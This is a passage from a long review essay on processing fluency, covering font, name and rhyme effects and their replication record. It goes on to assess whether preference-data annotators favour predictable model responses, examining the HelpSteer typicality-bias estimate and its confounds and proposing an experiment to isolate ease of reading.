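In 2014 Newman and others extended the claim to people's names. Participants judged people with easily pronounced foreign names more favourably than people with difficult ones, and were more likely to believe trivia claims attributed to people with easy names. In 2017 Silva and others found, across ten studies with 608 people in total, that online sellers with pronounceable usernames seemed more trustworthy. Silva's co-authors included Newman and Schwarz, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. The result still makes an effect on trust more plausible than one on the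 perceived risk of additives. It is less clear whether either result would hold for a large, new sample of names judged by people from many countries.

### Rhymes

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh reported in 2000 that people rated rhyming sayings as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour than non-rhyming versions. For example, one group rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", and another rated a version that ended in "unmasks". The effect was much smaller when the experimenters told people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

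Rhyming sayings may seem truer because a rhyme makes the last word easier to predict. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh also suggested that people use beauty as a sign of truth. A rhyme may make a new saying sound like an old proverb, and people trust proverbs because earlier generations have presumably tested them. Replacing a word to remove the rhyme can change the meaning slightly too, and "unmasks" may be a less apt word than "reveals".

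Later evidence is limited. In 2022, Kara-Yakoubian and others found that people judged statements more accurate when the second half reversed the structure of the first, as in "beauty is truth, truth beauty". That supports a broader effect of style on belief. But in 2013, Filkuková and Klempe found no significant difference in the credibility of advertising slogans when the questions focused on the slogans' content. There is no well-known, large direct replication of the original experiment.

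### Why the record is uneven

Small samples caused much of the difficulty in replicating these findings. With 20 people in each of two groups, the standard error of d is about $\sqrt{2/20}$, or 0.32, so a result is significant at the usual threshold only if the observed d is at least 0.64. If the true effect were 0.2, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it at least threefold. Researchers would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

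Selective publication makes this worse, so Meyer and colleagues asked other researchers for unpublished replications. Corrections still spread slowly. By November 2025, Collins had counted 1,442 citations of the 2007 paper, compared with 349 and 139 for the two main papers that failed to replicate it.

Some manipulations were also weak. Readers rated Sans Forgetica only 0.7 points more difficult than Arial, and most presumably still found it fairly easy. A small difference in ease may have no measurable effect on memory, let alone on reasoning. This matters for annotation because unusual wording may add only a third of a second to an eleven-second read.

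The failed findings all claimed that hard fonts make people think or learn *better*. For that to happen, a reader has to notice the difficulty, respond with more effort, and benefit from it. In Xie and colleagues' data, people felt less confident and spent longer, but the extra time brought no benefit. An annotator who prefers the familiar ear answer only has to let ease influence her judgment. Failed experiments on maths problems are therefore poor evidence against such an influence, and better evidence that the field once accepted striking results too readily, including some about judgments.

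### Can the theory explain any result?

Suppose researchers print one ear answer in grey type and ask people to rate it. Lower ratings would fit misattribution, unchanged ratings would fit discounting, and higher ratings would fit overcorrection or a naive theory that favours difficulty. Fluency theory can explain any of these results after the fact, so none of them can count against it.

Defenders reply that real effects often depend on moderators, which are conditions that strengthen, weaken or reverse them. This is reasonable in principle. People clearly can treat difficulty as good or bad, as they did with everyday and gourmet cheese. Unkelbach's training experiment is a stronger example because he created the condition and could predict which way judgments of truth would shift.

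A moderator that researchers propose only after a failed replication needs a new test. After the first failures with maths problems, Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley suggested that hard fonts help only people with high cognitive ability, because others can't solve the problems however long they think. Meyer and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- In four experiments at Yale, students averaged 2.16 correct answers with normal fonts and 2.09 with hard ones.
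- Scores on a standard intelligence test didn't predict who benefited from the hard font.
- Among 2,145 people who could solve all three problems after hints, the averages before the hints were 2.46 and 2.45.

It is also unlikely that the hard font helped some people and hurt others, with effects that cancelled out on average. If it had raised half the scores by 0.55 and lowered the other half by 0.55, regardless of ability, the variance of scores would have grown by about $0.55^2$, or 0.30. Instead, the variance was 1.45 with normal fonts and 1.44 with hard ones. The results also varied across the 17 experiments no more than expected by chance, so any undiscovered moderator probably has little effect.

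Expecting a test may change how hard-to-read text affects learning. *Testing Expectancy, but not Judgements of Learning, Moderate the Disfluency Effect* (2018) reports that it did, but Xie and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared experiments. Such comparisons can miss a real effect of expecting a test because the experiments differ in many other ways, but a single positive result isn't enough to settle the matter either.

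Researchers can also predict a reversal before collecting data. *Can processing fluency lead to increase of perceived risk?* (2012) identified three situations in which ease should signal danger. In a country at war, for instance, a city's name may be familiar because of news about the fighting. The predictions could fail, and two of them apparently did, since the reversal appeared only for the cities.

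To test the defence properly for written answers, researchers could first measure whether each person associates difficult prose with expertise or with carelessness. Weeks later, the same people would rate many pairs of easy and hard texts with the same content. The researchers would register in advance their predictions of who would prefer which version and by how much, and would check that people found the hard versions harder to read. If beliefs about difficulty didn't predict which version people preferred, researchers could no longer use naive theories as an explanation.

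Tests of moderators need large samples. Detecting a d of 0.2 between two equal groups takes about 780 people in total. Detecting that an effect is 0.2 larger in one half of the sample than in the other takes about four times as many, or roughly 3,100. Most of the experiments that first suggested moderators had well under 200 participants.

### Where the findings stand

*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* reports that researchers have replicated repetition's effect on belief many times. This effect has much firmer support than any of these findings, and firmer support than mere exposure or the effect of needlessly complex wording. The confidence ratings below are rough judgments of how likely each original claim is to be right.

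| Original claim | Best current estimate | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hard fonts improve reasoning | d = −0.01 on the maths problems, from 17 experiments | Very low |
| Hard fonts improve learning | d = −0.01 for recall, with some coding errors in the meta-analysis | Low |
| Sans Forgetica improves memory | No benefit, and sometimes harm | Very low |
| Hard text makes people expect to remember less | d = −0.43, from eight effect sizes | Fairly high |
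| Shares with easy names rise more at first | No firm estimate; easy names do go with wider ownership and higher valuations | Low to moderate |
| Additives with hard names seem more harmful | Near zero for newly invented names | Low |
| People with easy names seem more trustworthy | Positive in several studies by overlapping teams, size uncertain | Moderate |
| Rhyming sayings seem truer | Probably positive, but smaller when people focus on the content | Moderate |

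## Do annotators favour predictable text? Evidence from preference data

Few of the experiments on ease and familiarity asked people to compare model responses, but annotators do this when they produce preference data. In several datasets, the response they rated higher was also the more probable one under a base model somewhat more often than chance. It is harder to show that annotators favoured these responses *because* they were predictable.

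### The typicality bias hypothesis

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed typicality bias to help explain mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving a few stock responses when many others would be just as good. For example, models asked to name a US state kept answering with a few states such as California and Texas. Researchers had mostly blamed the training algorithms. Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators' choices would narrow a model's responses even if the reward model and the training were perfect.

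*Verbalized Sampling* has since appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and some researchers treat its explanation as established. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists the bias as a root cause of mode collapse, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) repeats the finding that annotators favour probable responses. Both papers take their claims about the bias from *Verbalized Sampling*.

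The hypothesis draws on several findings from psychology. Zhang and colleagues cite Zajonc and Bornstein for the claim that people like frequent content more, and Tversky and Kahneman for the claim that easily recalled content seems more likely. But Zajonc's participants rated invented words, characters and faces, and Bornstein combined experiments of that kind. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how common things were. Zhang and colleagues also cite two reviews, by Reber and others (2004) and by Alter and Oppenheimer (2009), for the claim that content that is easy to process seems truer and better. The first is mainly about beauty. The second covers some research on written texts, including Oppenheimer's experiments, in which each person read only one version of a text.

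They also claim that people accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe. One of the works they cite for this, by Meyers-Levy and Tybout (1989), complicates the hypothesis. Participants evaluating new products preferred those that differed moderately from their category to typical ones. An annotator might likewise prefer "thins its air" to a stock phrase if she could make sense of it.

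These works make typicality bias a reasonable guess, but none of them is about choosing between two answers to the same question, so the evidence for the bias has to come from preference data.

### The estimate from HelpSteer

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the response really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the typicality bias. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the more probable of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

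*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used to estimate $\alpha$. A single model wrote four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. About 200 American annotators rated the responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Zhang and colleagues used these ratings to form 6,874 pairs of responses, matched on prompt and correctness rating. They calculated each response's average log-likelihood per token and tested whether the difference within a pair predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating. $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. The standard error was 0.07 in both cases, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

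With the estimate of 0.57, a response one standard deviation more probable than its partner is 1.42 times as likely as that partner to get the higher rating, which gives it about a 59% chance. The two ear answers may differ by more than one standard deviation. If the unusual one averages two bits more surprisal per word, and each word is one token, the gap is 1.39 nats (natural-log units). The familiar answer would then get the higher rating 69% of the time, from $1/(1+e^{-0.57 \times 1.39})$.

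These percentages probably describe only pairs in which one response was rated more helpful. Zhang and colleagues presumably dropped ties, because the analysis requires a preferred response. HelpSteer's 37,120 responses would form roughly 50,000 pairs, but the largest analysis included only 28,283. That analysis included pairs with different correctness ratings, adjusted for the difference, and gave slightly lower values of $\alpha$ (0.46 and 0.49).

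### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also checked 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets, using five smaller base models. The preferred response had the higher likelihood in about 54% to 62% of pairs. The margin of error for samples this size is about two percentage points, so even 54% is above chance.

These results are weaker evidence about annotators than the HelpSteer estimate. Most of the datasets lack separate correctness ratings, so Zhang and colleagues didn't match the pairs on correctness, and annotators may have preferred correct answers to which the base model also assigned high probability. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, one of the four datasets. The labels in another, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so they aren't evidence of human preferences.

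The likelihoods from larger base models generally agreed with the preferences more often. Smaller models usually predict people's reading times better, so if annotators were responding to ease of reading, the smaller models' likelihoods should arguably have predicted their preferences better too. The pattern fits better with the idea that larger models' likelihoods better reflect the quality of the content. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because even the smallest models in this comparison had about four billion parameters, far more than the models that predict reading times best.

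### From a preference to a narrower model

To show how typicality bias would cause mode collapse, Zhang and colleagues start from the same idealised training as Shapira and colleagues, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Here $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the reciprocal of its meaning in the earlier formula, and the best solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

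The reward contains $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. Putting the reward into the solution therefore gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two equally useful answers, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Usefulness cancels out, so after training the odds in favour of the likelier answer are $(0.6/0.4)^\gamma = 1.5^\gamma$ to one. If $\alpha$ is 0.57 and $\beta$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 6.7 and the likelier answer appears 94% of the time.

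However, this example uses $\alpha$ in a way that doesn't match how Zhang and colleagues estimated it. They measured the effect of the *average* log-likelihood per token, while the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the *whole* response. For responses of $N$ tokens, the average is the total divided by $N$, so the measured $\alpha$ implies

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{N\beta}.$$

HelpSteer responses average about 497 characters, or around 125 tokens at four characters per token. The table shows how often the more likely answer would appear after training, with $\alpha = 0.57$.

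| Penalty strength β | γ if α applies to the whole response | Likelier answer | γ if α applies to the average over 125 tokens | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 65% | 1.005 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 3.85 | 83% | 1.02 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 94% | 1.05 | 60% |
| 0.005 | 115 | Nearly 100% | 1.91 | 68% |

With the per-token estimate, training barely changes the odds unless the penalty is very weak. Developers sometimes use weak penalties. For example, when Wang and colleagues trained models for comparison, they set $\beta$ to 0.2 in one method and 0.005 in another. The two versions of the formula agree only for single-token answers. For longer answers, the HelpSteer estimate supports the direction of the argument but not the large exponents.

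Estimating $\alpha$ from total log-likelihood wouldn't be a simple fix. Every extra token lowers the total, so longer responses nearly always score lower. If annotators like longer responses, the estimate could even come out negative.

Other evidence supports the general claim that training can amplify a preference annotators share. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) added signatures to responses and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour responses signed with women's names. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. After DPO, the smaller of their two main models signed with women's names 96% of the time, up from half.

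But Ferrara and colleagues also found that a preference's strength in the data doesn't determine how much training amplifies it. In MultiPref, a dataset from 227 real annotators, the preference for Markdown formatting was about as strong as the preference for much longer answers. Training on these data increased the smaller model's average answer from 289 tokens to 385, but raised the share of answers with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. The formula for $\gamma$ therefore can't reliably predict how far a real model will narrow.

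Zhang and colleagues' remedy for mode collapse is to ask a model for several responses with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. The result shows that trained models can still produce varied responses, but it doesn't test the hypothesis about annotators either, because the remedy could work just as well if something other than their preferences had caused the narrowing.

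### Why choices alone can't identify the bias

Ferrara and colleagues prove a result that applies directly to the estimate of $\alpha$. Annotators' choices can show that one annotator favours some feature more than another does, but they can't show how much of a preference that *all* annotators share is bias. In Zhang and colleagues' equation, any number $c$ can move from the bias into the true usefulness:

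$$r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} = \left(r_{\text{true}} + c \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) + (\alpha - c)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

Both descriptions predict the same choices. If $c$ equals $\alpha$, there is no bias and predictable responses are better. More data of the same kind can't settle which description is right, so researchers need a measure of usefulness that doesn't come from the choices. Zhang and colleagues use the correctness rating, and their conclusion depends on how completely it measures usefulness.

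### Equal correctness isn't equal quality

In HelpSteer's guidelines, a correct response is accurate and covers everything the prompt asked for. Annotators rate clarity separately, as part of coherence, and give lower coherence scores to responses with confusing wording, contradictions or repeated information. Two responses can therefore be equally correct even if one is much easier to follow. Annotators should rate the clearer one as more helpful, and coherence and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.63 across the dataset.

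In their automatic evaluation of models, Wang and colleagues took lower perplexity under a base model as a sign of a more coherent response. Zhang and colleagues treat a preference for more probable text as bias when responses are equally correct. Both can be partly right, since confusing sentences are usually improbable, but so are many inventive ones. Zhang and colleagues' published regressions adjust for correctness but not for coherence.

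The correctness ratings are also imprecise. HelpSteer had only one annotator per response, and a rating of 3 covers anything "mostly accurate and correct with a small amount of missing information". Two responses rated 3 could easily differ in what they leave out. If a large base model assigns a higher probability to the more complete one, $\alpha$ will include some of the effect of true correctness.

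Many HelpSteer prompts also include a document for the model to summarise, rewrite or answer questions about. The base model calculates a response's probability given that document, so sentences close to the original will often be probable even if their wording is rare elsewhere. In one worked example in the guidelines, the task is to summarise a passage on blue light in two sentences. One response copies the passage's first sentence, and its sample helpfulness rating is 0. A base model would probably assign the copied sentence a high probability. In tasks like this, likelihood partly measures how closely a response follows the source, and following it closely can make the response better or worse.

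It's also unclear whether annotators saw the responses to a prompt together. Wang and colleagues say that annotators rated each response independently, but the guidelines mention "a variable number of outputs" for each prompt. If different people rated the two responses in a pair, differences in their strictness add noise. If one person rated both, comparing them might have made a difference in ease of reading more noticeable.

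HelpSteer2's annotators compared responses directly and explained their choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that only 5.9% of these explanations involved stylistic factors, as classified by a language model. The guidelines told annotators to focus on substance, and the low figure suggests that this instruction had some effect. But an annotator could call a response "clearer" without mentioning style, even if it seemed clearer mostly because its wording was familiar.

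### Length and format

Longer responses may have higher average likelihoods even if their phrasing is no more ordinary. The first few tokens of a text are hard to predict because the model has little context, and in a short text they make up more of the average. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found this problem in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they measured the predictability of very short stories. One response consisted only of the word "Silence" and scored 6.2 nats per token.

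They reduced the problem by giving the model the writing prompt before each story. Zhang and colleagues' formula also takes the prompt into account, which should help. But each sentence of an answer still makes later sentences easier to predict, so long answers could keep an advantage. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of six models, the three with the lowest perplexity averaged 1,125 characters per response, while the other three averaged 742. Six models are too few to establish a general relationship, but this difference is a reason to check length.

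People also tend to prefer longer responses. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report that the preferred responses in Chatbot Arena votes averaged 192 words and the others 160. In MultiPref, a response at least one and a half times as long as its partner won about 73% of the time. Responses with Markdown won at about the same rate against responses without it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in its data as consistent but modest.

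In HelpSteer itself, length and helpfulness correlate at only 0.20. Length is therefore unlikely to explain all of $\alpha$, but it could explain part of it, because the published analysis doesn't adjust for length. Formatting could have a similar effect. A base model can easily predict "3." after "1." and "2.", so a numbered list may raise the average likelihood. If annotators like lists because lists are easy to scan, $\alpha$ would include that preference even if the annotators didn't care about the wording inside the lists.

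A longer answer may also contain more useful information, and a list may be easier to use. To test what people think of a feature itself, researchers have to change it and keep the rest of the response as similar as possible. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them again without it, so both versions in each pair were rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

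On average, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with the exaggerated features (−0.12), while a strong reward model's choices correlated clearly positively with them (0.36). People and reward models agreed fairly well about lists but often disagreed about jargon. One jargon-filled rewrite replaced a plain remark about healthy blood pressure with the claim that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Yet in data used to train the reward models, when only one of two responses contained jargon, that response had won 54% of the time. So a feature can be more common in winning responses even if people don't like it for its own sake.

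Of existing experiments, this one comes closest to testing typicality bias, but none of its five features is familiarity. Jargon is the nearest, but it changes how technical and difficult a response is as well as how predictable its wording is.

### Do trained models prefer predictable stories?

If preference training teaches a model to write predictably, it might also teach the model to reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on models of about seven billion parameters from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They compared the base models with versions taken after supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to imitate example answers, and after DPO, in which they learned from preferences.

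The models wrote 1,389 very short stories, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The researchers used the base model of the other family to measure how predictable each story was. Stories by the trained OLMo-2 models were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those by their base model, and stories by the trained Zephyr models were 24% to 25% less surprising.

Nearly all of this drop came with supervised fine-tuning, before the models had learned from any comparisons, so preference data can't have caused that part of it. DPO did make the stories more predictable to each family's own final model. Other work points more strongly to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the diversity of answers and DPO reduced it. A model's stories can become more predictable without becoming more alike, so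 both findings may be correct.

Each model judged pairs of stories written by the other model family, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each story being better. They adjusted for length and showed each pair in both orders. In the main estimates, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. The data are consistent with an increase of up to about five points for pairs that differed greatly in predictability.

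Asking which story was more *creative* worked badly. Both base models usually preferred an intact story to the same words in random order, but every trained judge failed this check. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. The same judges passed when asked which story was better, so the results from that question are more reliable.

These results can't settle what human annotators prefer. The judges were language models, which have no experience of ease that could affect their choices, and they were not reward models trained to predict human choices. Zephyr's link to human preferences is weaker still, because its preference training used UltraFeedback, which was labelled by GPT-4. Even if human annotators had a strong typicality bias, Zephyr could not have learned it directly from that data. The study does show that a model's writing can become more predictable without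 the model favouring predictable text much more when it judges.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, made them less predictable but also produced incoherent stories. One described a river as long gone and then asked how it could be missing from a map. Choosing the least predictable of several ordinary stories had a similar drawback.

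The two researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. Eight pairs are too few to prove much, but the result illustrates the difficulty with HelpSteer. When unpredictable text is more often broken, people may prefer predictable text because it is better written.

### An experiment that would isolate ease

An easy first step would be to reanalyse HelpSteer with coherence, length and formatting added to the regression, and see how much $\alpha$ falls. Controlling for coherence could lower $\alpha$ too much, because annotators may have given higher coherence ratings to text that merely felt easy to read. Results with and without coherence would give a rough range for $\alpha$. Researchers could also repeat the analysis with a small base model or word-pair counts, as suggested earlier.

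A decisive experiment would change how familiar the wording is to the annotator without changing anything else about the answers. Skilled writers could produce a few hundred pairs like the two ear answers, with the same claims, order, length and layout. A second group of readers, who don't know the experiment's purpose, would reject any pair in which one version was inaccurate, ungrammatical or hard to understand. This would avoid the broken stories that spoiled Nik Khah and Bahreini's attempt.

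Before comparing any pairs of texts, the annotators would spend several sessions reading other short texts. For each pair, a random half of the annotators would read the unusual phrases during these sessions. One annotator might read "thins its air" several times in passages about mountains and aircraft, while another read the same facts in conventional wording. Both groups would read the same facts so that repetition wouldn't make the claims more believable to only one group.

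Everyone would then compare the same pairs, so if annotators who had seen the unusual phrases chose the unusual answers more often, accuracy, length and format couldn't explain it. The answers would also be no clearer to the traveller with sore ears, who hasn't read the practice texts. This design also avoids the problem that Ferrara and colleagues identified, because choices *can* reveal a difference between annotators, and the experiment creates one at random.

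To check that the practice texts had worked, researchers would need to record reading times and ask some annotators how easy each answer felt to read. They should also ask afterwards which phrases people remembered, since recognising a phrase might affect a choice regardless of how easy the answer was to read. Both answers should appear at the same time. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on the French government's public site for comparing models, warns that people may judge a response more favourably because it arrives faster.

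To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between the two groups, the experiment would need about 1,570 comparisons per group. It would need more in practice, because choices by the same person or about the same pair tend to be alike.

A separate group of readers could test how clear the answers are to ordinary users. Each would read only one version and answer questions about it. If readers understood the two versions equally well and equally fast, but annotators still preferred the predictable one, the preference would be hard to justify as a judgment of clarity. If the preference also weakened among annotators who had practised with the unusual phrases, familiarity would be the likely cause. If practice sped up their reading but didn't change their choices, ease of reading would be a poor explanation, and researchers would have to look for another one in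 the wording.
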